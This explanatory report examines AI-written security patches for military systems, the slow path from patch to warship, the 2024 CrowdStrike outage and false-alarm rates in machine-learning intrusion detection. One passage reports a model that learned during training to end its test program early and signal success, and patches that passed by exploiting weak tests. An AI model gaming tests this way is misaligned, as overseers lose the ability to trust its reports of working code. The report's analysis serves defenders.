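| Zhang and colleagues, MultiRetrieval | Those that passed the tests | 54% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | Those that passed the tests | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues, the contest's top two systems | Those submitted to the contest | 84% and 79% |
| Team Atlanta, best agents of early 2026 | Those that passed the tests | About 80% |
| *Why LLMs Fail* | All | 25% |
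| 1Password | All | 26% |

The lowest figures do not contradict the 80% because they include many faulty patches that a test would have caught. In *Why LLMs Fail*, 51% of the patches neither fixed the flaw nor kept the program working properly, and ordinary testing should stop most of those. The 10% that kept the program working but left it insecure are more worrying.

Recent models also have low success rates. EnGenious' *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (2026) reports that 1Password used two of them, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to write 6,080 patches. The patches covered only six flaws, so the average success rate depends heavily on which six the company chose. When the models received carefully checked guidance about the flaw and its repair, 31% of the patches were correct, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. A cyber reasoning system writes much of this guidance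 itself when it locates the cause of a flaw, so a mistake at that step can spoil a patch that the model might otherwise have got right.

The 80% may also be too high. Team Atlanta ran each agent only once, because checking patches by hand took so much work. The contest's flaws had been public for months by then, and newer models may have seen them in training. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a test published in September 2026, in which about one AI fix in four was a memorised copy of the developers' own patch. In the same test, judging patches only by whether they stopped the crash inflated the success rate 1.83 times, so an apparent 60% would really be about 33%.

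Flaws are also harder for AI to patch when the proper repair lies somewhere the crash report does not mention. *Prism*, a 2026 repair system, fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge (84%), according to its developers. Of the 21 flaws of this kind, it fixed 13 (62%).

Systems that checked their patches more thoroughly did better in the contest. They tried each patch against several crash-causing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model criticise the patch. Shellphish fuzzed its patched programs for five minutes each, and all 11 of the patches it submitted were correct. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was also selective about what it submitted and lucky in the flaws it patched.

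The system that writes the patch should also have no access to the tests. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model, rewarded during training for passing all its tests, learned to end the test program early and signal success. It also cites a finding that 31% of the patches that passed on SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, exploited weak tests.

If about 80% of passing patches are correct, a base that installed 100 of them without further review would install about 20 bad ones. An incomplete patch leaves the hole open while the staff believe they have closed it. A patch that removes a function can do more harm than the flaw would have, if no attacker would have found the flaw. Expert review catches many of these errors, but it now costs more than the patches. Zhang and colleagues spent $222 on language models for the MultiRetrieval experiment and a person-week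 checking the results by hand.

### The claims for newer models

Anthropic has made the largest claims about AI's ability to find software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Project Glasswing ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,000 findings, of which Anthropic rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

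Anthropic and six outside security firms examined 1,752 of the findings that Claude Mythos had rated severe. *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (eWeek) reports that they confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real and 1,094 (62%) as severe. That is a low rate of false alarms for an automatic search, and it is the best available evidence that the model finds real flaws in bulk. However, Anthropic was one of the examiners, and the result does not cover the thousands of findings that nobody had checked. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (Help Net Security) reports that, in a smaller sample of 27, the model had rated the severity of 14 wrongly, 13 of them too high. A team that followed the model's ratings would have begun with the wrong repairs.

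The model can also show that a flaw is dangerous by producing a working attack. In Anthropic's own test, it did so in 181 of 250 attempts, starting from known crashes in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' scripts, Help Net Security reports. Outside experts are impressed, but less than Anthropic's language might suggest. In June 2026, more than 100 of them wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

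There is less evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irregular scored its ability to attack networks and evade detection, which does not show whether its patches are correct. No outside study of those patches seems to have been published.

Repair has not kept up with discovery. By its May update, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November 2026 the totals were 5,087 disclosed and 629 patched, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The number of disclosed flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. More patches should follow, because maintainers had only just heard of some of these flaws, but finding more flaws achieves little until somebody fixes them.

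### Mythos at the Pentagon

On 12 May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the Pentagon was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch flaws across the US government, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two failed to agree on how the military could use the company's models, and Anthropic had sued to reverse the decision. Michael said that the Pentagon would still remove Anthropic's other products, but he called Mythos "a national security moment" because it was particularly good at finding and patching flaws. He expected OpenAI, xAI and Google to catch up soon.

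A month later an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had gone much further at a hearing on 11 June, claiming that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks enemy ones. KIRO 7 reports that the official cautioned that finding a flaw within hours does not mean exploiting it in that time, and that the NSA declined to comment. The official's version is safer to rely on, but it is still secondhand, and neither the official nor Warner said how many flaws there were, how serious they were or whether anybody had patched them.

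Rudd's two organisations have also set up a task force to bring commercial models onto their most highly classified networks, known as the "high side", according to unnamed Politico sources cited in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A Cyber Command officer leads the group, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. Its task is to assess how the models could run there safely, which suggests that most of that work had yet to be done in May. The models could be used for more than finding flaws for the defence, and Cybersecitalia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive* presents the task force mainly as a way to strengthen American attacks. It adds that Rudd neither confirmed nor denied the report. DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that by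 August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, and that the agency had taken a key part in a voluntary government programme for testing them.

These dealings also show the danger of depending on one supplier. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching them off for every customer. A defender who relied on either model would have lost it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its patches. The finalists in DARPA's contest agreed to publish their systems, so an armed force can run the software itself, but this only partly reduces the dependence on suppliers. About 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so without those companies' models the published systems would have to rely on others that the finalists used much less.

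### From open-source code to weapons

DARPA gave the entrants in its contest source code, the text that programmers write. The armed forces may have only the compiled program for an old radar or missile, meaning the instructions that the processor executes, because the contractor kept the source code or lost it. Compiling usually discards the programmer's comments, most names and much of the structure. The compiled fuel program would lack the words "unit name" and the statement that it may occupy 16 bytes. An analyst would see only instructions that copy bytes to an address, and would have to infer how many bytes were safe to copy.

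Repairing a compiled program is also awkward, because inserting a length check would shift every instruction after it, and other parts of the program refer to those instructions by position. The repairer usually puts the check in an unused area of memory and overwrites one instruction with a jump to it. The program runs the check and then jumps back. This takes memory and time, which can both be scarce in a controller that must send a correction to a valve every few milliseconds. A test that examines only the program's outputs would not detect that they now arrive late.

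Entrants in DARPA's 2016 contest patched compiled programs automatically, but the programs were simplified. DARPA's later Assured Micropatching programme took on the more realistic problem of making small repairs to the compiled software of older equipment and giving assurance that the repairs do not disturb its other functions. Language models have helped less with compiled software than with source code. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to analyse the compiled software in medical devices, and that its research director, Trent Brunson, describes the difficulty as still unsolved. According to the security company Penligent, Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview can reverse-engineer compiled programs. That ability would help in finding flaws, but the claim does not cover repairing them safely.

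Even with the source code, weapon software would lack much of what made the contest possible. The contest projects came with harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to a chosen part of the code so that a fuzzer can run it millions of times. The organisers did not score five projects that lacked harnesses. Two of these, the FreeRTOS kernel and lwIP, are an operating system and a networking package for small embedded devices, and were probably the entries most like the software inside military equipment. A missile's guidance program also needs sensor readings, which somebody must simulate before a fuzzer can run it. A flaw that depends on the real hardware may never appear in the simulation.

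The models were also trained on a great deal of open-source code and many of its patches, whereas a classified program has no public patch to memorise. If about a quarter of AI fixes for public software are memorised, the success rate on secret software is likely to be lower. A lack of specialised knowledge can also lower the success rate. Patching agents failed to fix one of the contest's flaws because they lacked details of how a standard for industrial cameras manages certain memory addresses. That standard is published, but a weapon's internal message formats usually are not.

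Military equipment can still benefit indirectly, because manufacturers build open-source components into their products. After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to search widely used software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, says operators of safety-critical systems are most interested in the tools' ability to test their own patches. An armed force would need that ability most, provided it can supply tests that resemble the real equipment. Few operators have signed up. Theori had agreements with fewer than five organisations that run critical infrastructure, and one of its researchers, Tyler Nighswander, said the biggest obstacle was getting permission.

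## Why does a finished patch take so long to reach a military system, and what if it is rushed?

In the final of DARPA's AI contest, producing a patch took 45 minutes on average. But a patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, which can take months on a military system. Part of the delay is testing to keep the patch from doing more harm than an attacker would, and part is waiting in queues.

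Suppose the mistake in the air base's fuel program, a missing length check, also turns up in a destroyer's weapon control system. The destroyer's faulty program receives aircraft positions from other ships and passes them to the computer that aims the missiles. The contractor has finished a one-line patch, but the destroyer is at sea.

### From the contractor to the ship

The contractor's engineers first install the patched program on a copy of the ship's equipment ashore and check that it still works with the radar, displays and launcher. They also check timing, because a delay would give the aiming computer an outdated position for the aircraft. Shipyards refit ships of the same class at different times, so a patch that works on one ship's configuration may not work on another's.

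Safety engineers then check whether the patch could make the system do anything dangerous, such as fire without an order. Because the existing safety certificate covers only the unpatched version of the software, they must trace everything the patch can affect and retest those parts, which can take far longer than writing the patch did.

The system also needs an authority to operate, which means a senior official must formally accept the cyber security risk of running it. Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a study for the American research centre CSET, that the official approves the software together with the people and procedures around it, for one mission and at most three years. Once the system is approved, the programme must document any "significant" change and may have to submit the system again, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. The manager of the destroyer's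 system can install the patch and argue later that it was a small change, or hold it for a review that may take months.

A technician still has to carry the approved patch aboard because the weapon network has no permanent outside connection. The technician copies the file to a disc or memory stick, scans it on a separate machine and checks its digital signature, a code that shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since.

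Then the crew waits for a maintenance window, either a port visit or a time when another ship can cover them, because they can't restart the weapon control system while the ship may have to defend itself. Before installing anything, they save a complete copy of the working system and make sure they can restore it. If the patch fails at sea and they can't restore the old system, the destroyer loses the use of its missiles.

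### What auditors have found

Nobody seems to have published how long each of these stages takes on a warship. Even for authority to operate, which applies across the US government, Carroll searched public and internal repositories and found no benchmark for the whole process or any part of it. People also count from different dates, a programme manager from the award of the contract and an authorising official from the day a complete file arrives. One security firm's survey of 20 of its projects found times of up to 36 months, but such figures mostly concern whole systems and probably overstate the wait for a patch.

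The reasons for the delay are clearer than its length. An authorising official may oversee hundreds of systems with a handful of staff, and is held responsible for breaches but not for delays, so asking for more documents is always the safe choice for the official. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical fixes "were sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval. This is one person's belief, and the fixes were for operational faults, but it suggests that delays can also kill people.

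The Pentagon inspector general's *Summary Report* (DoW OIG, 2026) draws on 12 audits from the previous seven years and describes how missed testing, deferred approvals and uneven deployment create a backlog of patches. The size of the US military information network alone makes patching hard, since it comprises more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments and connects over 3.2 million devices. In one case, the agency that runs much of the Pentagon's computing was offering staff mobile apps with known vulnerabilities, including a vulnerability that NIST had published in August 2020. The department had carried out 35 of the auditors' 41 recommendations, but similar weaknesses kept appearing in different parts of the department. The inspector general concluded that officials must reconsider their timelines because attackers can now target a known weakness within hours.

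An audit of Air Force bases comes closer to the destroyer's problem because it concerns the control systems behind services such as power and water. Assessors had found vulnerabilities in these systems between 2019 and 2021. DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) reports that officials at five bases had dealt with some of them, partly dealt with others, made plans for a third group and taken no action on the rest. The published version blacks out the numbers. Faster approval would not have helped, because all five bases lacked staff with the expertise to do the work, and officials at other bases had misunderstood what the assessments covered and so did nothing.

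Vague contracts are a further problem for weapons. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed five weapon programmes in 2021. Carroll reports that three of them had signed contracts that used phrases such as "cyber resilient" instead of specific cyber security requirements. When officials later explain what they want, the two sides have to amend the contract, which delays the programme.

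### Attempts to shorten approval

AI has made the wait for certification more noticeable by shortening the engineering work that comes before it. One investor described a company that finished a six-month engineering project in two weeks and then spent a year on certification, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026).

In 2021 an Army security review delayed a Covid contact-tracing app for six months because of a change to one line of code. Frustrated officers built automatic checks that take about five minutes. Wills (2026), in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, reports that approval time fell from seven months to an average of two hours. Wills writes for Army Cyber Command, whose team built the system, and gives no figures on how many faults the faster review misses.

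Project Gatekeeper offers such checks to commercial suppliers. The Army launched it on 23 October 2026, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. A company uploads its software to an isolated test environment, where automatic tools scan the code for vulnerabilities and compare it with the security requirements. Within minutes, the company learns whether the software has passed and, if not, what it must correct. The platform also produces the documents that an authorising official needs. Commercial AI models do part of the analysis, but officials still decide whether to accept the risk (MeriTalk, *Army's Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*).

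The Army's claim that Gatekeeper cuts evaluation "from months to minutes" compares the slowest cases under the old process with the target for the new one, and leaves out the time an official takes to decide. The old process could take days or weeks, and as long as nine months for some projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Project Gatekeeper aims to clear vendor code in minutes*. Accounts differ on who may use the platform. The Vanguard USA reports that companies can test software without an Army sponsor, while MeriTalk's *Army to Launch AI-Powered Project Gatekeeper This Week* reports that they must first find an Army customer. Both could be true if a company can run the tests alone but needs a customer before an official will approve anything.

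A wider reform began in September 2025, when the Pentagon replaced its old approval framework with the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. According to MeriTalk, the new framework has five phases, starting with design, and ten principles, including automation and continuous monitoring. Under the old framework, officials approved a system as it stood on one day, although every patch changes the system. Under continuous authorisation, which an Air Force software unit pioneered in 2018, the official approves the process for building and testing the software, and updates that pass through that process need no new approval.

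Carroll considers the new construct too recent to judge and expects it to work best for software hosted in the cloud. A destroyer that goes weeks without sending data ashore is poorly suited to continuous monitoring. Older equipment might be connected only partially, which the Pentagon's chart, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, allows with isolation and a further risk review. Congress has also tried to change the incentives through the defence act for 2026, which requires deadlines for these approvals, a way to appeal when they stall and written reasons for delay.

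However, under a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026, AI-written code counts as unverified and a person must approve any change to a security-critical or safety-critical function, according to GitLab's *The Pentagon wants to know who checks code when AI writes it*. GitLab sells software for managing such approvals. If its account is right, an AI system may write the destroyer's patch but may not send it to the ship on its own.

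Even very fast approval may not get the patch aboard any sooner. Suppose the destroyer can accept patches only in port, 90 and 180 days after the contractor finishes the patch. If testing and approval take 100 days, the patch misses the first visit and is installed on day 180. Cutting testing and approval to 85 days would allow installation on day 90, but cutting them further, even to one day, would not make it any earlier.

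### What happened on 19 July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a single automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, showing what can happen when a defender skips the slow stages. Machine learning had no part in the failure. The faulty file held ordinary patterns for the software to match, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such files as separate from the AI models in its product.

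CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, runs on each protected computer. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. New versions of the sensor, which include its AI models, go through long tests and a Microsoft certification scheme. Between versions, the company sends out small files describing new attack techniques, which sensors can then recognise without a change to their code.

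In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern to catch attackers who misuse the channels through which programs on one computer exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed for five months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never looked for a value there. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in that field. When the sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, it read invalid memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

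Several checks could have caught this:

- An automatic validator examined the new file, but it compared the file with the definition, which had 21 fields, and not with the 20 values that the sensor really supplied.
- The tests during development all used a wildcard in the last field.
- The sensor did not check that the entry existed before reading it. The fuel program had a similar fault, although it wrote past the end of its memory instead of reading.
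- The company had stress-tested the new type of pattern when it introduced it, but did not run each later pattern through the sensor before release.
- It did not release the file in stages.

Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024) says the outage affected "millions of Windows devices", and Microsoft estimated 8.5 million at the time. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the file, protecting computers that had not yet received it. But the sensor's kernel driver loads early in start-up, so a computer that already had the file tended to crash again before it could download the correction. Somebody usually had to start the machine in a reduced mode without the driver, then delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. Staff restored many systems within hours, and about 99% of the sensors were online again ten days later,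 as CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) records.

The failure is a weaker argument against fast updates than it looks, because running the new file for a few minutes on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault, and so short a delay would have made almost no difference to customers. The company had concentrated on testing code and treated the pattern files as mere data, although a bad file could stop a computer just as surely as bad code. Armed forces that speed up their own security updates could easily make the same mistake.

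### When is it worth skipping the tests?

A longer test leaves the flaw open for longer, so the owner needs a way to compare the risk of an attack with the risk that the patch causes an outage. Let *h* be the chance per day that an attacker exploits the flaw, *T* the number of days testing takes, and *A* the loss from a successful attack. Let *F* be the loss if the patch causes an outage, and let *p0* and *p1* be the probabilities of that outage for an untested and a tested patch.

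Installing at once costs *p0* × *F* on average. Testing first costs *h* × *T* × *A* while the flaw stays open, plus *p1* × *F* afterwards. The owner should therefore install at once when

*h* × *T* × *A* > (*p0* − *p1*) × *F*.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on whether the expected loss from attacks during the test is greater than the expected loss that testing prevents. Suppose the daily chance of exploitation is 0.2%, the test takes 14 days, an attack causes a loss of 100 in any unit, and 3% of untested patches fail compared with 0.5% of tested ones. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.002 × 14 × 100 = 2.8. For an office system whose outage also causes a loss of 100, testing saves 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, so the owner should install the patch at once. For a weapon control system whose outage causes a loss of 1,000, testing saves 25 and is worth the wait.

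The office decision is close, and a 12-day test would reverse it. For the weapon, testing is the better choice as long as it takes no more than 125 days. The same invented figures can be used to calculate the cost of a third course, in which the owner tests for 14 days and the patch then waits in a queue until day 180. The chance of an attack during those 180 days is about 30%.

| Course of action | Average loss, office system | Average loss, weapon control system |
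|---|---|---|
| Install at once | 3.0 | 30 |
| Test for 14 days, then install | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Test for 14 days, then queue until day 180 | 31 | 35 |

On these numbers, two weeks of testing cuts the weapon's average loss by about three-quarters, but the wait in the queue more than cancels that benefit. The destroyer would be better off with an untested patch on the first day than with a tested one after six months.

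In practice, *h* is the hardest number to find, and it changes over time. Once a supplier releases a patch, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one, so the danger rises for everyone who has not yet installed the patch. A hostile state may instead save its attack for a war, when an outage would also do the most harm.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If a patch has a 3% chance of disabling each of ten destroyers independently, the navy will probably lose none and almost certainly no more than one or two. If all ten share the same fault, there is a 3% chance of losing them all on the same day. The average number of ships lost is the same in both cases, but a navy can cover for one missing destroyer and not for ten. The rule also assumes that the patch closes the hole, and it requires someone to weigh lives and equipment on the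 same scale.

### Reducing the risk of a quick patch

Owners can usually stage a release instead of installing a patch everywhere at once or waiting. They install it on a small group of machines, watch them for a while, and move on to a larger group only if the first keeps working normally. CrowdStrike adopted staged release after its faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* says customers can now also control how they receive such updates. If the company had begun with one computer in a thousand, about 8,500 would have crashed.

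Releasing a patch in stages works less well for a navy because it has so few identical machines. If a patch causes a fault that strikes each machine on 1% of days, the fault will almost certainly appear on the first day in a first group of 1,000 office computers. On a destroyer with one weapon control system, there is an 87% chance that the fault won't appear in the first two weeks.

A digital copy of the ship can make up for some of this. Engineers run the ship's software against simulated sensors, feed it recordings of real radar data and repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without risking anybody. The results are only as reliable as the copy is accurate, and the copy must include any changes technicians have made since the last refit. GAO recently found problems with the testing of new ships. ExecutiveGov reports that the Navy funds digital test tools one programme at a time,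 which harms its testing. According to GAO, the Navy also has no plan to replace its ageing self-defence test ship, a remotely operated vessel that lets it test defences against incoming missiles without a crew aboard. A risky change to a missile system would ideally be tested the same way.

Automatic rollback limits the damage when testing misses a fault. The computer keeps the old version in a separate part of its storage and starts the new one on trial. If the new version doesn't signal in time that it is working, a simple timer that runs independently of it restarts the computer with the old version. Rollback that covered the pattern files as well as the program could have spared many of CrowdStrike's customers the manual repairs.

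Rollback also restores the old vulnerability, and an attacker who can make the new version appear to fail may be able to trigger a rollback deliberately. The timer will not detect an error in a program that runs smoothly but places every aircraft slightly too far north. The computer also should not switch versions during an engagement, so the crew needs a way to delay the rollback until it is safe.

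The destroyer can also guard the flaw against attack until its next port visit. DoW OIG explains that Pentagon policy distinguishes mitigation, which lessens the effects of a problem, from remediation, which corrects it. Mitigation here could mean a filter that rejects any message with an impossible length before it reaches the faulty program. Engineers can install the filter without changing the certified weapon software, but they still have to test it, because delaying or rejecting genuine aircraft positions is dangerous.

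A filter that shields an unpatched flaw lowers *h* in the timing rule. If it stops nine attacks in ten, the expected harm from a 14-day wait falls from 2.8 to 0.28, and even the office system's operators should test the patch before installing it. But the filter only covers the routes its designers knew about, and someone who gets onto the network behind it can still reach the flaw. The filter also makes the patch seem less urgent. A ship with a working filter is easy to leave off the list at the next port visit, and a technician who replaces the filter two years later may not know that the program behind it still needs the patch.

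## How does machine learning detect an intruder, and how often is it wrong?

Patching every known flaw does not stop an intruder who uses an unpublished one or logs in with a stolen password, so the defence then depends on detecting the intruder. Machine learning helps because it can pick out hostile activity that no fixed rule describes. But hostile events are so rare that even an accurate detector can raise a hundred false alarms for every real one, and the US Army seems not to have published the figure that would show whether its own detector does so.

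### Three ways to recognise an attack

A detector reads records of events such as log-ins, program starts and flows. A flow is a summary of one exchange between two computers, showing how long it lasted, how many bytes went each way and how the messages were spaced.

The oldest approach compares each event with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Someone first has to capture and analyse an example of the attack. Signatures raise few false alarms, and an analyst can see why one matched. They miss attacks that nobody has seen before, and an attacker can often evade a narrow signature by changing the file slightly. A signature might have caught the file that the intruder uploaded at the air base if he had already used it elsewhere, but it could not have caught the use of the supply clerk's password, because the password was genuine.

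A classifier learns from past events that analysts have labelled hostile or harmless, and it can recognise a variant of a known attack that matches no signature. It needs many examples of both kinds, preferably from the network it will protect, and an analyst has to spend time labelling each one. It tends to miss attacks unlike any in the examples.

Anomaly detection learns without examples of attacks. The program builds a model of normal activity and scores each event by its distance from that model, so a clerk who logs in to one machine after another at two in the morning scores high. Building the model requires a long record of harmless activity. If an intruder was already on the network during that time, the model treats his activity as normal. Because the method treats unusual activity as hostile, it also flags a clerk who works late before an exercise. It misses a spy who is active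 only during office hours.

Intruders who "live off the land" are hard to catch with any of these methods. They bring no malicious software and use the administration tools already on the machine, so their commands resemble an administrator's. American defenders became much more worried about this after Volt Typhoon was disclosed in May 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*.

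### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 90% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, let *b* be the share of events that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless events that the detector flags. The share of alarms that are real is

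*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Because *b* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *f*. A perfect detection rate would add only ten true alarms and raise that share to 1%, while cutting *f* to 0.001% would raise it to nearly half. The last column of the table is again based on a person taking six minutes to review each alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers on duty at all times |
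|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | About 1 in 5,600 | About 2,100 |
| 1% | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,100 | About 420 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 110 | 42 |
| 0.001% | 100 | Nearly 1 in 2 | Fewer than 1 |

Researchers do propose detectors that belong in the top row. *From Detection to Response* (2026) describes a false-positive rate below 5% as critical for preventing alert fatigue, in which analysts see so many false alarms that they stop taking alerts seriously. Stefan Axelsson explained the problem in 2000, but according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" rate must be.

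Developers who know about the base rate can still underestimate how many false alarms it will cause. The detector of malicious commands described in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate. They still advised against making it much stricter, because they would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss an attack. That is reasonable only if there are enough analysts to check the alarms. The US military information network produces billions of events a day, according to Modern War Institute's *Advantage Defense*, and each billion would yield 10,000 false alarms even at the rate in the bottom row.

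Combining evidence improves these numbers. An intruder usually produces more than one event. If he produces ten, and a strict threshold gives the detector only a 30% chance of catching each, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, provided the chances are independent. The network's owner can therefore accept missing more single events in return for far fewer false alarms. A second check on each alarm also helps. If it lets through 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 81 true and 100 false alarms remain of the original 10,090. Real checks are seldom independent, though, because harmless activity that sets off one program, such as an employee working late, will usually set off the next.

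### The Army's Panoptic Junction

SC Media's *New Army Cyber Command tool leveraged by Defense Department* reports that Army Cyber Command first built Panoptic Junction, a monitoring system, to automate routine tasks and then adapted it to look for living-off-the-land activity. The system draws on records from eMASS, the platform the Pentagon uses to authorise its computer systems. AI functions combine these records with intelligence about attackers to work out which risks most apply to a particular part of the network. A second set of AI functions then searches that part's event logs for anomalies and malicious activity. If the air base's records showed a web page that accepts uploaded files, the system might direct the search to the server behind it.

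The design makes sense because attacks are rare compared with harmless events. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. If the search covers events among which attacks are ten times more common, about 8% of the alarms are real, instead of 0.9%. However, the search depends on the accuracy of the records, which may omit a server added after the system was approved.

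Officials have praised the prototype's results since the first assessments in April 2024. That October, Morgan Adamski, then executive director of Cyber Command, spoke of "a lot of great successes" but gave no numbers (DefenseScoop, *Cybercom seeing successes with Panoptic Junction artificial intelligence capability*). *Forging the Future* (2025), by Roman, who heads public affairs for Army Cyber Command, gave the first figure, an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) repeated it that August. In October 2026 Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, put the rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA, which took the remark from *National Defense* magazine.

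None of these accounts gives a false-positive rate, and a detection rate means little without one. A program that flagged 87% of all events at random would also catch 87% of the attacks. On the network with 10 million events a day, a detector with an 87% detection rate would raise 87 true alarms, but it might also raise 100 false ones or 10,000. The Army evidently had some false positives, because reducing them was one aim of the 12-month pilot that followed the prototype.

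The test conditions also seem to be unpublished, including how many attacks the tests contained, who carried them out and on what kind of network. If the system caught 13 of 15 attacks, the result would be 87%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. The rise from 87% to "roughly 90" would then be no evidence of improvement.

It is also unclear what the system missed. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who then led Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that the missed detections were "either unsuccessful attacks or behaviors that could be categorized as benign". But a failed attack is worth detecting because the attacker may try again, and benign behaviour should never have counted as an attack. Testers need to define what counts as an attack before they see which events the system missed.

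### New attacks and new networks

Academic researchers publish their test conditions and report less flattering results. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors using a public collection of network traffic recorded over five days in 2017. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless flows. All four caught at least 99.9% of the attacks from families in their training data.

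Zaro next removed one family of attacks at a time, retrained the detectors and tested them on the missing family. The average detection rate fell to 76% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and to 40% for XGBoost, which also uses decision trees. Two neural networks averaged 26% and 23%. Anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not make up for the lost detection, although they are supposed to be good at catching novel attacks.

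The collection also has few examples of the attacks that should worry armed forces most. After Zaro removed duplicates, the collection held about 267,000 flows from attacks that flood a service with traffic, but only 36 from infiltration, the category closest to a spy moving through a network. That was too few to test, so Zaro left infiltration out.

Detectors also get worse over time, because the network and the attacks on it change until the patterns a detector learned no longer fit. Researchers call this concept drift. Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earlier traffic of each kind and tested them on the later traffic. Their false-positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, even though the recordings spanned less than a week. On a network with 10 million events a day, that increase would add 40,000 to 60,000 false alarms a day. *Concept drift mitigation through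 community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected which features stay useful over time, and tries to build a detector from the stable ones.

Detectors can get worse more from being moved to another network than from the passage of time. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small detectors on traffic from one industrial test network. They measured each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real and equals 1 for a perfect detector. All four scored about 0.97 on the original network. Without retraining, they scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third.

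The detectors had learned a shortcut. The decision tree relied most on whether traffic had a destination port, the number that normally identifies which service a network message is meant for. Traffic without one made up 40.5% of the attack traffic on the first network but less than 0.5% of the attack traffic on each of the others. On the third network the tree still caught 98% of the attacks, but it did so by flagging nearly all traffic. Only 7.2% of its alarms were real, on a network where 7.3% of the traffic was hostile.

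Labelled examples from the second network partly solved this problem. When Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 of them, the tree's score rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but one of the neural networks did not improve with any amount of new data. The models were tiny and used only the 16 coarse features available in all three collections. A larger detector with richer data might transfer better.

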